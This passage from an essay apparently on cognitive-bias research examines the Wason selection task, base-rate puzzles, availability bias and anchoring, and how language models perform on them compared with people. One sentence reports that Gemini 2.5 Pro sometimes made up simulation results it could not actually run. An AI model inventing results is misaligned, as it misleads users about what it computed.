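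- **The *q* card.** Under dependence, 10 per cent of all cards have *p* and *q*, and 9 per cent have *q* without *p*, so a *q* card has *p* on its back 53 per cent of the time. Under independence, it does so 10 per cent of the time. Finding *p* raises confidence in dependence to 84 per cent, and finding not-*p* lowers it to 34 per cent. The expected gain is 0.16 bits.
- **The not-*q* card.** Finding *p* on its back would refute dependence, but the chance of this is only 5 per cent. Otherwise confidence in dependence creeps up from 50 to 53 per cent. The expected gain is 0.05 bits.
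- **The not-*p* card.** Its back shows *q* 10 per cent of the time under both hypotheses, so the gain is zero.

On these figures, someone who may turn two cards should choose *p* and *q*, which is the most common human answer.

The order changes when *p* is common. If half of all cards have *p* and the hypotheses are independent, a not-*q* card is quite likely to reveal a counterexample. The table gives the same calculation for that case and for an intermediate one.

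| Card | P(*p*) = 0.1, P(*q* given not-*p*) = 0.1 | P(*p*) = 0.19, P(*q* given not-*p*) = 0.5 | P(*p*) = 0.5, P(*q* given not-*p*) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| *q* | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| not-*q* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| not-*p* | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the same two cards are correct under both the information norm and the logical key. The defence of the common human answer therefore depends on Oaksford and Chater's rarity assumption, that people treat *p* and *q* as rare properties.

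### How well the model fits people, and whether it excuses them

Oaksford and Chater pooled 34 abstract versions of the task, with 845 subjects. The *p* card was chosen by 89 per cent, *q* by 62, not-*q* by 25 and not-*p* by 16. Their model gives the same order, but it ranks *q* above not-*q* because they considered only values of P(*p*) and P(*q*) for which *q* scores higher. They also had to add a small constant to every card's score, because some people choose not-*p* even though it would otherwise score zero.

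Rules containing "not" provide a better test. In the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", the second half describes something common, because most cards lack a 2. The model therefore predicts that people will favour the 2, the card that could show the rule to be false. People do switch in this way. With ordinary rules, they chose the card that fits the second half about twice as often as the card that conflicts with it, but with a "not" in the second half, they chose the conflicting card about three times as often as the fitting one. But Jonathan Evans had already proposed a simpler explanation, matching bias, which is a tendency to choose the cards named in the rule and overlook the word "not". The rule names the 2 with or without the "not", so the two accounts make the same prediction here.

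Even a perfect fit would only describe what people do. Choosing the 2 is reasonable only if rarity is a reasonable assumption, and in the vowel puzzle it seems false. About 19 per cent of letters are vowels and half of all digits are even, which gives the middle column of the table. On those figures the 7 is worth about six times as much as the 2. One experiment in the pooled data used vowels and even numbers, and 17 of its 24 participants chose the even number while 7 chose the odd one. Oaksford and Chater argue that rarity holds in the everyday environment, where most things don't cause sickness, for example. This is a good defence of a general habit, but it doesn't make the 2 a good choice in this puzzle.

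The instructions also pose a difficulty for the information norm. Stich prints a version in which subjects had to name the cards "absolutely essential to see" in order to answer "decisively" whether a rule was true "for these cards". If the rule covers only these four cards, turning *p* and not-*q* settles the question, while turning *p* and *q* may leave it open because the not-*q* card could still break the rule. The information norm suits someone who treats the cards as a sample to learn about a wider pattern, and these instructions make that reading hard to defend.

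Other critics objected to the model's mathematics. Evans and David Over argued that the model was normatively wrong. Its measure gives a gain of zero when someone's confidence in a hypothesis moves from 25 to 75 per cent, because they are exactly as uncertain as before, even though they have learned a lot. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis agrees with logic. Oaksford and Chater answered these critics in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996). The first objection can be met by measuring how far a person's beliefs move instead of how much their uncertainty changes. Averaged over the possible results, this gives each card the same value as the original measure. Oaksford and Chater rejected Laming's analysis, and in a later review, *Optimal data selection*, they still held that some version of their model explained the task best.

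### What Chinchilla chose

Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, gave the selection task to Chinchilla, a base model from DeepMind. They wrote new rules so that the model could not just recall published answers. Twelve rules were realistic, such as one that passengers travelling outside the United States must have shown a passport, and twelve were arbitrary, such as one that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion. Others used invented words ("if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope").

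Chinchilla chose from a fixed set of answers instead of writing its own. The researchers measured how much the question raised the probability of each sentence of the form "You need to flip over the ones showing X and Y", and counted the sentence with the largest increase as the model's choice. Chinchilla therefore always chose exactly two cards, and random guessing would be right one time in six. This format also rules out the second most common human answer, *p* alone.

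The model did significantly better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. It gave the logically correct answer at most about half the time, and in many conditions no more than a fifth of the time.

An expanded version of the study, published in 2024, added four models and a comparison with people. All the models did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. So did people, but the benefit was clear only among the slowest 15 per cent, who took more than 80 seconds. According to the fitted regression, these participants solved a typical realistic rule about 38 per cent of the time and a typical arbitrary one about 16 per cent. The estimates for everyone else were about 12 and 8 per cent, both worse than guessing. A 50 pence bonus for a correct answer did not clearly help.

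### Thorstad's defence of the model

The first case study in *Cognitive bias in large language models* applies the information norm to these results. Thorstad notes that many theorists now think people do and should treat the selection task as a problem about probabilities. Chinchilla's choices roughly match that account, including what he describes as a significant tendency to turn the *q* card. Anyone who excuses the human answer on these grounds should therefore excuse the same answer from a model. This vindication depends on Oaksford and Chater being right about people, which Thorstad does not try to prove.

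He gives two reasons to be even more optimistic about models. Critics have doubted that human minds can do the calculations that Bayesian theories require, but language models seem to have plenty of computing power. He also thinks Chinchilla quickly learned to treat the puzzle as a logic problem and solve it that way, whereas it is unclear whether people can.

The second reason rests partly on a misdescription of the experiment. Thorstad writes that Chinchilla went through five rounds of pretraining, with rewards for logical answers. Dasgupta and colleagues instead put five solved problems in the prompt before the question and did not train the model further. The examples changed its answers, but a model can follow a pattern in its prompt without learning anything that lasts.

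The improvement was also uneven. Realistic examples helped with realistic rules and with rules made by shuffling their parts, but did little for arbitrary or nonsense rules. Accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules improved more with examples of their own kind, but stayed well below accuracy on realistic rules. The information norm is needed mainly to excuse errors on abstract rules, and the evidence that Chinchilla could switch to logic is weakest for those rules.

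The reason about computing power also gives the argument little support. The researchers scored ready-made answers, so Chinchilla had no opportunity to write out a calculation. It may have done something equivalent internally, but we can't tell from its size whether it did.

The pattern of errors is a more serious problem for the defence. In the 2024 version, models chose *p* and *q* less often than people did, and more often combined the not-*p* card with one of the two number cards (or their equivalents). No values of P(*p*) and P(*q*) can justify that pair, because not-*p* is always worthless and replacing it with *p* would always be at least as good. GPT-3 made a similar mistake by choosing A and K when Binz and Schulz changed the order of the cards. The details depend on the scoring method, since some models' errors looked more like people's without the correction for how probable each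 answer was to begin with.

### Following a norm or copying an answer

If a model did choose *p* and *q* as reliably as people do, its choices would conform to the information norm, assuming rarity, but the model might not be weighing information. It could have learned from human writing that people discussing such rules usually mention the cards that match them. Testing the model on new rules would keep it from reciting a memorized answer, but it could still choose the matching cards out of habit.

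Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that a model may copy people's faulty inferences, or may come to rely on familiar content because this helps it predict text, most of which describes believable situations. They propose changing a model's training data to find out which is true. The selection task also allows a test that needs no retraining. An experimenter could tell the model that one card in ten has *p*, and then in a new conversation that half of them do. A model that follows the information norm should switch from the *q* card to the not-*q* card, while one that merely repeats the popular answer should keep choosing *q*.

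For Thorstad's purposes the difference may not matter, because on his surrogate account, whether a model's response is a bias depends only on whether the same response would be a bias in a human. That is a reason not to criticise the answer, but it doesn't show that the model reasoned well, just as a reasonable answer copied from a neighbour doesn't show that a student is skilled at probability.

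### Belief bias and the word "valid"

Thorstad treats the selection task as one example of a wider tendency for prior knowledge to affect reasoning in ways that logic does not allow. Belief bias is the best-known case. It is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not the conclusion follows. Consider two arguments from Dasgupta and colleagues:

- All students read. Some people who read also write essays. Therefore some students write essays.
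- All students read. Some people who read are professors. Therefore some students are professors.

Both arguments are invalid, since the readers mentioned in the second sentence may not include any students. People often accept the first but are much less likely to accept the second. Evans and colleagues reported in 1983 that subjects accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

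Chinchilla showed the same bias more strongly. In the 2022 regression, its odds of calling an argument valid were about 47 times as high when the conclusion was believable as when it was unbelievable. Actual validity multiplied the odds by less than 3.

A Bayesian can defend this tendency by saying that a good argument should leave its conclusion probable, and that a conclusion is more likely to end up probable if it was probable to begin with. But Thorstad also describes a stricter probabilistic standard, from the philosopher Ernest Adams, that doesn't support this defence. An argument is valid on this standard if every assignment of probabilities that makes the premises sufficiently certain also makes the conclusion sufficiently certain. Both arguments above fail for the same reason, regardless of their subject matter. Belief bias is reasonable only if the question is how likely the conclusion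 is, given everything one knows.

The experimenters asked whether the argument was valid, which seems to exclude that reading. In some runs they also began with instructions about evaluating logical arguments, but the bias was similar with and without them. Telling the subject which standard to use makes it fair to score the answers by that standard, but the subject may still have understood the question differently. In ordinary English a "valid point" is a reasonable one, and a base model has been trained on far more ordinary English than logic.

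Further results make a simple misreading less likely. When the prompt included solved arguments with nonsense words, which can only be judged by their form, Chinchilla became more sensitive to validity, but believability affected its answers about as much as before. When asked instead to choose the valid conclusion from all the possible ones, it did well and showed relatively little bias. Chinchilla could apparently tell which conclusions followed, at least when the format helped, so its errors in the yes-or-no version are better evidence about its performance than about its competence.

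The probabilistic defence fails altogether for a simpler task in the same study. Chinchilla had to complete sentences such as "If seas are smaller than puddles, then puddles are…". In the 2022 version, without examples, it did no better than chance when the correct ending contradicted common knowledge. Logic and probability theory both require "bigger than seas", because if seas are smaller than puddles, puddles are certain to be bigger than seas. Answering that puddles are smaller ignores the supposition.

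But the error depended heavily on the format. Showing the model five solved examples almost eliminated it. In the 2024 version, which gave brief instructions and showed both possible endings, Chinchilla was close to perfect and the researchers found no significant effect of belief.

### Rules about what people must do

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested nine newer models on the selection task. They compared 80 descriptive rules, such as one about prime numbers and lowercase letters, with 80 deontic rules, which concern what someone must or must not do. For example, if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves. Models could choose any number of cards and scored a point only for exactly the right set. The table gives the percentage correct when models were given no worked examples. The first four models reason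 before they answer.

| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5 | 38.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5 | 52.5 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2 | 21.2 |

Every model did better with deontic rules than with descriptive ones, as people do. Asking Llama to reason step by step raised its deontic score to 83.8 per cent and lowered its descriptive score to 45.0 per cent.

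Abe and colleagues put "not" into half of the rules' second clauses to test for matching bias. Gemma 3 27B showed the bias clearly on descriptive rules. It chose the card named in the second clause 70 per cent of the time when the clause had no "not", which was wrong, and 80 per cent of the time when it did, which was right. It hardly ever chose the other card for that clause. Human subjects behave in much the same way. Oaksford and Chater's model would also predict this pattern, so we cannot tell from this result whether a language model is weighing information or matching words. The strongest reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, chose the card that could falsify the rule 95 per cent of the time in both cases.

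Deontic rules need their own answer keys. If the rule is that a visitor is *allowed* to enter when the lamp is on, no card could reveal a violation, so the correct answer is to turn none. Abe and colleagues left such rules out for this reason.

Some of their descriptive items have a less obvious problem. One rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, the opposite side does not contain a word describing a feeling. The four faces were a musical note, a percentage sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the answer key listed the percentage sign and "Sad". Both gpt-oss models also turned "Fast", and lost the point. But the "Fast" face doesn't show a musical note, so on a literal reading the rule applies to it, and its back might contain a word for a feeling. A solver can safely skip that card only if they know that every card has a symbol on one side and a word on the other. Wason's subjects had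 that information, but the basic prompt that Abe and colleagues print does not include it.

This reading would lead a careful reasoner to turn an extra card mainly when the first half of a rule contains "not". Qwen3 14B turned the card that fits the second half in 50 per cent of those cases, and in only 5 to 10 per cent of the others. The ambiguity can't explain every error, since a rule that begins "if a number is not prime" doesn't apply to a face with a letter on it. But some of the gap between deontic and descriptive rules may come from the answer key.

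## Bayes' rule as the standard: base rates and prior knowledge

Oaksford and Chater's model of the selection task uses Bayes' rule to work out how much each card would change a person's beliefs. Other puzzles take their answer key directly from the rule. It connects the probability of a hypothesis *H* before some evidence *E* comes in, known as the prior, with its probability afterwards, known as the posterior:

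P(*H* given *E*) = P(*H*) × P(*E* given *H*) / P(*E*).

The legal scholar Alex Stein, in *Behavioral probability*, illustrates the rule with a tax agency that audits one firm in ten. Suppose a steep rise in reported expenses is three times as common among audited firms as among firms in general. A firm that reports such a rise then has a 30 per cent chance of being audited, three times the prior of 10 per cent.

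A base rate is a prior that comes from how common something is in a group. Psychologists have found that people can give priors too much or too little weight. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, which introduces a collection of research on the subject, Ward Edwards's early experiments showed that people changed their beliefs too little when they received new data. Kahneman and Tversky later showed that people often ignore base rates and so give new data too much weight.

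### The cab problem

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known example, a cab causes an accident at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85 per cent are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. The task is to estimate the probability that the cab was blue.

The usual answer is 80 per cent. The table shows what the witness would say about 100 of the city's cabs.

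| | Witness says "blue" | Witness says "green" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cabs | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Green cabs | 17 | 68 | 85 |
| All cabs | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The witness says "blue" for 29 of the 100 cabs and is right about 12 of them, so the answer is 12/29, or about 41 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same result, 0.15 × 0.8 / 0.29. The popular answer, 80 per cent, correctly states how often the witness is right across all 100 cabs, but that figure combines 96 per cent accuracy when the witness says "green" with 41 per cent when the witness says "blue".

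### What the answer of 41 per cent assumes

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior, but not which prior to start with. The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model can satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have a terrible prior.

The answer key for the cab problem uses the share of blue cabs in the whole city as its prior, as if the guilty cab had been picked at random from all of them. But the relevant group is cabs that cause accidents at night and drive off, and the puzzle doesn't give the share of blue cabs in that group. If that share is above 20 per cent, the cab is more likely to be blue than green, given the witness's report. The share would reach 20 per cent if blue cabs had only about 1.4 times as many such accidents per cab as green ones.

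Tversky and Kahneman tried a version in which the two companies were about the same size but green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of the accidents. The median answer fell to 60 per cent. People used the base rate more when it seemed causally relevant. The new wording also describes a more suitable group, so people were partly right to treat the two versions differently, though 60 per cent is still well above 41.

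The answer key also assumes that the witness makes errors at the same rate whatever the mix of cabs. Suppose the court tested the witness with equal numbers of blue and green cabs. In the street, a witness who knows that most cabs are green might want a clearer view before saying "blue". In a standard model of perception, impressions of each colour follow a bell curve. Under that model, a witness who sets the threshold for saying "blue" to minimise mistakes would call about 42 per cent of blue cabs blue, but only 3 per cent of green ones. A report of a blue cab would then be right about 71 per cent of the time.

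The answer key's figure of 41 per cent is therefore correct only under the intended assumptions, because it does not follow from Bayes' rule and the printed numbers alone. Those assumptions are natural for a puzzle, and probably few people who answer 80 per cent have considered any others.

### Cohen's objection to using the base rate

Cohen objected that the mix of cabs was irrelevant. He argued that the witness's accuracy depends on causes that are the same on every occasion, such as the way eyes work, whereas the number of green cabs elsewhere in the city had no effect on this accident. He concluded that 80 per cent was a reasonable answer.

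Cohen offered a medical comparison. A patient has one of two diseases, and disease A is 19 times as common as disease B. A test that is right 80 per cent of the time for each disease indicates B. Bayes' rule gives a probability of 83 per cent for A, but Cohen thought the patient should choose the treatment for B. His reason was that the patient cares about one case, while a hospital administrator might want the most successes overall.

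We can check this advice by imagining 1,000 such patients, 950 with A and 50 with B. The test indicates B for 190 of the patients with A and 40 of those with B. If all 230 choose the treatment for B, 40 get the right one, compared with 190 if they all choose the treatment for A. Each patient cares only about their own case, but none has information that would make the treatment for B the better choice. The cab argument has a similar problem. In a city with no blue cabs, the witness would still call a fifth of the cabs blue, and all of those reports would be wrong even though the witness's eyesight would be unchanged.

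Cohen's objection is more convincing when the patient does know something else. If A is common only because it affects the elderly, a young patient should use the base rate for young people instead of the overall figure. This does not justify ignoring base rates altogether.

Stein defends people much as Cohen does. He argues that mathematical probability gains precision by leaving out the details of particular events, and that people who reason from causes are following Cohen's "Baconian" theory instead. This may well describe how jurors think, but Baconian support can only be ranked, not expressed as a percentage, so it cannot justify the answer "80 per cent".

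A courtroom puzzle may also make people think of legal norms. Koehler and Shaviro describe a disagreement among legal scholars over whether juries should be allowed to use base rates. Someone could think it unfair to use the size of a cab company's fleet as evidence against it in court, and still accept 41 per cent as the probability.

### Monty Hall and the host's rule

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host opens one of the other doors, reveals a goat and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining door. The published answer is that switching wins the car two-thirds of the time, but most people think it makes no difference.

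Either answer can be correct, depending on how the host chose the door. The table shows 300 games with each kind of host.

| | Host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat | Host opens one of the two doors at random |
|---|---|---|
| Goat appears, car behind the contestant's door | 100 | 100 |
| Goat appears, car behind the remaining door | 200 | 100 |
| Host reveals the car | 0 | 100 |
| Switching wins when a goat appears | 200 of 300 | 100 of 200 |

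The contestant sees a goat behind an open door whether the host chose that door at random or always reveals a goat. But a host who opens doors at random is more likely to reveal a goat if the contestant has already picked the car, so the goat is evidence that they have, and it raises the probability from a third to a half. A host who always reveals a goat provides no such evidence. If the host offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car, switching always loses.

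Bayes' rule is the standard in all these versions, but each has its own correct answer. Stating only that the host knows where the car is does not determine the answer, because he may not have been required to open a door and offer a switch. The careless-host version would be a better test for language models, which have probably been trained on many copies of the famous version. A model that repeated the published answer would give two-thirds when the correct answer is a half.

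### Natural frequencies

The cab table uses what psychologists call natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single imagined group. They make this kind of problem much easier for people.

The forum post *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* describes a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent, and asks how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. In one replication, only 12 per cent of people gave the correct answer, 2 per cent, and the most common wrong answer was 95 per cent. In natural frequencies, 1 person in 1,000 has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive, so about 1 in 51 people with a positive result is ill. This answer also assumes that the test never misses a case, which the question does not state.

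Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that natural frequencies raised the share of correct solutions to such problems from 16 to 46 per cent. Gigerenzer thinks the mind evolved to handle counts better than percentages because, for most of human history, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. Other psychologists think counts simply make it easier to see that the ill people are a subset of those who test positive. They explain the frequency version of the Linda problem similarly.

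Natural frequencies also simplify the calculation. The figures 1 and 50 already include the base rate, so the reader only has to add and divide. Someone given percentages must first multiply each error rate by the size of the group it applies to. People who succeed with counts understand the last step, but may still not know that percentages need to be weighted. If counts help a language model, as they may have with the HIV question in the 2023 study, the simpler arithmetic is a more likely explanation than evolution.

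### Availability bias in a drug classifier

Puzzles state the base rate, but a language model also learns base rates in training. In *Mind the Biases*, Lin and Ng (2023) treated the effect of one such learned base rate as an availability bias. The availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1973, is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. For instance, people who had heard a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men remembered it as containing more women.

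Lin and Ng trained BERT, a small language model, to sort sentences about pairs of drugs into five categories. Four were types of interaction. The fifth, "negative", meant no interaction and made up 85.2 per cent of cases in the data. They then took 20 test sentences from each category, replaced the medical terms with "N/A" and gave the 100 dummy texts to the trained model.

They argued that an unbiased model could only guess at random, and so would use each category 20 per cent of the time. The bias score for a category is how far the model's use of it is from 20 per cent, in either direction. For "negative" it can be at most 80. The table's third column adds the 20 back to show how often the model chose "negative", and the last column gives the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) at identifying interactions in real sentences.

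| Training examples | Bias score for "negative" | Dummy texts labelled "negative" (%) | F1 on real interactions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3 | 46.3 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 77.7 | 97.7 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 39.7 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| 10,000 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 74.6 |
| 25,296 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.4 |

### Thorstad's reply

In his second case study, Thorstad argues that the model was right to favour "negative". He distinguishes between relying on how easy it feels to remember something and relying on the information itself. Relying on the information is irrational only if it is irrelevant or does not support the conclusion. The model learned in training that most drug pairs in the data do not interact. When a text provides no further evidence, a Bayesian relies on the prior, which here favours "negative". *Cognitive bias in large language models* adds that if the model made any mistake, it was to rely on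 the prior too little.

The 20 per cent figure also depends on how the data happened to be divided into categories. If the researchers had combined the four types of interaction into one category, an unbiased model would, by the same standard, have had to choose "negative" half the time, even though the drugs were the same.

The case against the uniform standard is stronger than Thorstad makes it, because Lin and Ng recorded only the model's top choice for each text. If a text contained no information and came from data like the training data, the best choice would always be "negative". A perfect Bayesian would therefore score 80, the worst possible score.

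Thorstad's description of the experiment is less reliable. He identifies the model as GPT-3, which Lin and Ng used only to write paraphrases for a separate experiment. He also says the bias increases with the amount of training data, as it would for a Bayesian growing more confident in the prior. But the scores jump from 26.3 to 77.7, fall to 39.7 and then rise again. A Bayesian who had seen a hundred typical examples would already know that most cases were negative, and would have no reason to become less sure of this after seeing a thousand.

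The right prior for a dummy text also depends on how the text was selected, as in the cab and goat problems. Lin and Ng took equal numbers from each category, so only 20 per cent of the dummy texts came from negative cases, not 85.2 per cent. The texts also kept some content, because only the medical terms were missing. One still said that a drug "competes with" something. A model that used such clues perfectly would have chosen "negative" for exactly a fifth of the texts and received a bias score of zero.

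Nobody told the model how the texts had been selected. It would be reasonable to assume that they resembled the training data, although a sentence full of "N/A" is some evidence that they did not. Thorstad is right that a rational model need not guess uniformly, but that does not make 85 per cent, or any other figure, the correct rate, so the experiment has no clear answer key.

Lin and Ng also report a result that is harder to explain by the prior. They retrained the model on 2,000 examples from each category, so only a fifth were negative, and tested it on real sentences. For three of the four types of interaction, its most common mistake was still to choose "negative". They suggest that this category has more influence because its sentences are more varied. A Bayesian might still defend these mistakes, since an unfamiliar sentence is more likely to come from a varied category than from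 a narrow one. To test that defence, we would need to know how probable each sentence was in each category.

### Tests with a known prior

More recent studies use tasks for which researchers can calculate the correct posterior. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models to act as a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated customer, then learns which one the customer preferred. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant has to infer the customer's preferences, which are hidden and stay the same across rounds.

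For comparison, a program applied Bayes' rule exactly, initially assuming that all 624 possible sets of preferences were equally likely. The researchers used new sets of flights to test what each assistant had learned. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 (%) | Correct after round 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian program | 58 | 81 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
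| Gemma 2 9B, before extra training | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on customers' actual choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57 | 76 |

The program's prior suits these customers, who, unlike real travellers, are as likely to want expensive flights as cheap ones. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. That is a sensible first guess about a stranger, so a low score after one round may mean only that the model's prior differs from the experimenters'.

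This cannot justify Gemma's failure to improve. If a customer keeps choosing expensive flights, the evidence should eventually outweigh any reasonable prior about travellers. A very strong prior would take longer to outweigh, but Qiu and colleagues also tried 30 rounds and found no meaningful improvement. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help much either.

Surprisingly, Gemma learned more from the Bayesian program's guesses, which were often wrong, than from the correct answers. The guesses were what someone could reasonably infer from the evidence so far, whereas the correct answers relied on knowledge the assistant could not yet have. The trained models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products.

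A model trained to copy a Bayesian program might produce the right recommendations without keeping track of the customer's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) looked for internal estimates of those preferences in the trained versions of Gemma. In the middle layers of the version trained on the program's guesses, the researchers could read off probabilities for the customer's preferences that were fairly close to the program's. Altering these internal states changed some of the recommendations, so the model used them to some extent. In the version trained on actual choices, the probabilities were less accurate and the model used them less.

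Another way to avoid arguments about the prior is to ask the model for its own. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude for their priors and likelihoods, then checked whether the models' posteriors followed from them. The answers were accurate overall, though the deviations from Bayes' rule were statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the models used base rates, because 99.0 per cent of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6 per cent of Claude's were infinite. An infinite ratio means the model treated the evidence as impossible unless the hypothesis was true, which makes the posterior 100 per cent whatever the prior.

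Researchers can also tell a model which norm to follow. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the beliefs of large models correlated moderately with the correct posteriors. All the models deviated from Bayes' rule in some way, even when instructed to use it, so the deviations did not come only from following a different norm.

The clearest results come from a task that leaves almost nothing to interpretation. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented eight classes of protein and six experiments for telling them apart. The made-up names kept the models from relying on what they already knew, and the prompt stated the prior and everything else needed to calculate the posterior. By the last experiment, models that answered without reasoning gave the true class a probability that was on average more than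 30 percentage points below the probability given by an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments.

When the models could reason before answering, their posteriors were almost exact, and most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly concluded that it needed to run a simulation, but it couldn't run one and sometimes made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and performed as well as the ideal Bayesian.

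## Ignoring irrelevant wording as the standard: anchoring and framing

Tests for anchoring and framing usually have no single correct answer, unlike the cab problem, where Bayes' rule gives one once we have settled the assumptions. The tester instead writes two versions of a prompt that differ only in a detail that should not matter. The norm is invariance, which means that the model should give the same response to both versions.

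In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) asked models to play a marketing manager deciding what share of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media. The models chose from 11 options between 0 and 100 per cent. In another version, the researchers first asked, "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" Nobody knows the right share, so the score depends on how far the answer moves between the two versions.

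*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused tests of this kind and defined a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from a correct answer that researchers can compute. But for questions like the one about the budget, it counted an answer as accurate if it matched the same model's choice without the added detail, which tests only for invariance. Average shifts in the three models were between 2.7 and 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. If a model chooses 40 per cent in one version and 60 in the other, we learn that the wording affected its answer, but not which answer was better.

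Few people would reject invariance itself, but there is disagreement about which differences are irrelevant. In the budget test, a program picked the figure of 87 without regard to the budget, but the model could not have known that. A colleague who asks a manager whether she intends to spend more than 87 per cent of a budget on something probably has a reason for mentioning such a high figure. If the manager has no firm view, she might sensibly move towards it.

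### Arbitrary and informative numbers

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the number 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Psychologists often express such results as an anchoring index, which divides the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

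(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36.

An index of 0 means people ignored the anchor, and an index of 1 means their estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. *Cognitive bias in large language models* gives an example where people may do this. When asked when George Washington was first elected president, they start from 1776, when they think the Revolutionary War began, and typically end up between 1786 and 1787. The correct answer is 1789, so the method works quite well. But for two decades, studies that tried to trace people's thinking found no sign of this process in experiments like the one with the wheel. Researchers came to define anchoring by its results instead. Some definitions require the anchor to be arbitrary, while others require it to have a disproportionate influence.

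Both definitions exclude ordinary learning from evidence. People will pay more for a house if the seller raises its listing price, but listing prices carry information about what houses are worth. It is a mistake to be influenced at all by an arbitrary number, but with an informative one like a listing price, the mistake would be to give it too much weight.

Tests of language models have not always separated these cases. In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) told GPT-3, for example, that the Mississippi was longer than 1,000 miles and then asked for its length. The statement is true and rules out a range of answers, so a model that was unsure of the length had good reason to use it. Yet about two-thirds of GPT-3's revised estimates across 14 such questions repeated the number in the prompt. GPT-3 misused relevant information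 in these answers, since a river longer than 1,000 miles is not 1,000 miles long.

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, told models that a wheel had landed on 95 and asked whether this was higher or lower than the percentage of African countries in the UN. They never asked for an estimate, so they could not measure whether the anchor had shifted it. Their answer key was "lower", because every African country is a member and the percentage is therefore 100. Google's Bard gave the percentage as 28, which they marked as false. But African countries make up 28 per cent of the UN's members (54 of 193), and the original question was surely about that share.

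### Misleading code

Jones and Steinhardt's main anchoring experiment used code instead of numbers. They took 164 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Each problem has the opening line of a function, a description of what it should do, some examples and a reference solution. In one problem, the task is to write a function that returns the elements two lists have in common. The researchers placed a misleading version of the function before this problem. It began like the reference solution but then only printed the two lists. After the problem, they supplied the same opening lines of the solution for the model to continue.

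The table shows results for Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time. Jones and Steinhardt left out problems whose whole solution would have appeared in the prompt, so the number of problems falls as the prompt includes more lines of the solution.

| Solution lines supplied | Problems | Correct without misleading function (%) | Correct with misleading function (%) | Exact copies of misleading function (%) |
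|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 32.9 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 127 | 47.2 | 29.9 | 39.4 |
| 4 | 99 | 60.6 | 46.5 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 47 | 70.2 | 57.4 | 14.9 |

The misleading function did not lower Codex's accuracy when Codex had to write the whole solution. When the prompt supplied one line of the solution, accuracy fell by 17 points, and Codex copied the misleading function exactly in two-fifths of the problems. In other problems it copied parts of the function, sometimes in solutions that worked.

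### Whether the earlier code was relevant

This experiment is Thorstad's third case study. He first points out that Jones and Steinhardt sometimes describe the models as adjusting their output from an anchor, although they have no evidence about the process. The history of research on people is a good reason for caution. But the charge of bias doesn't depend on that process, so his other two objections matter more.

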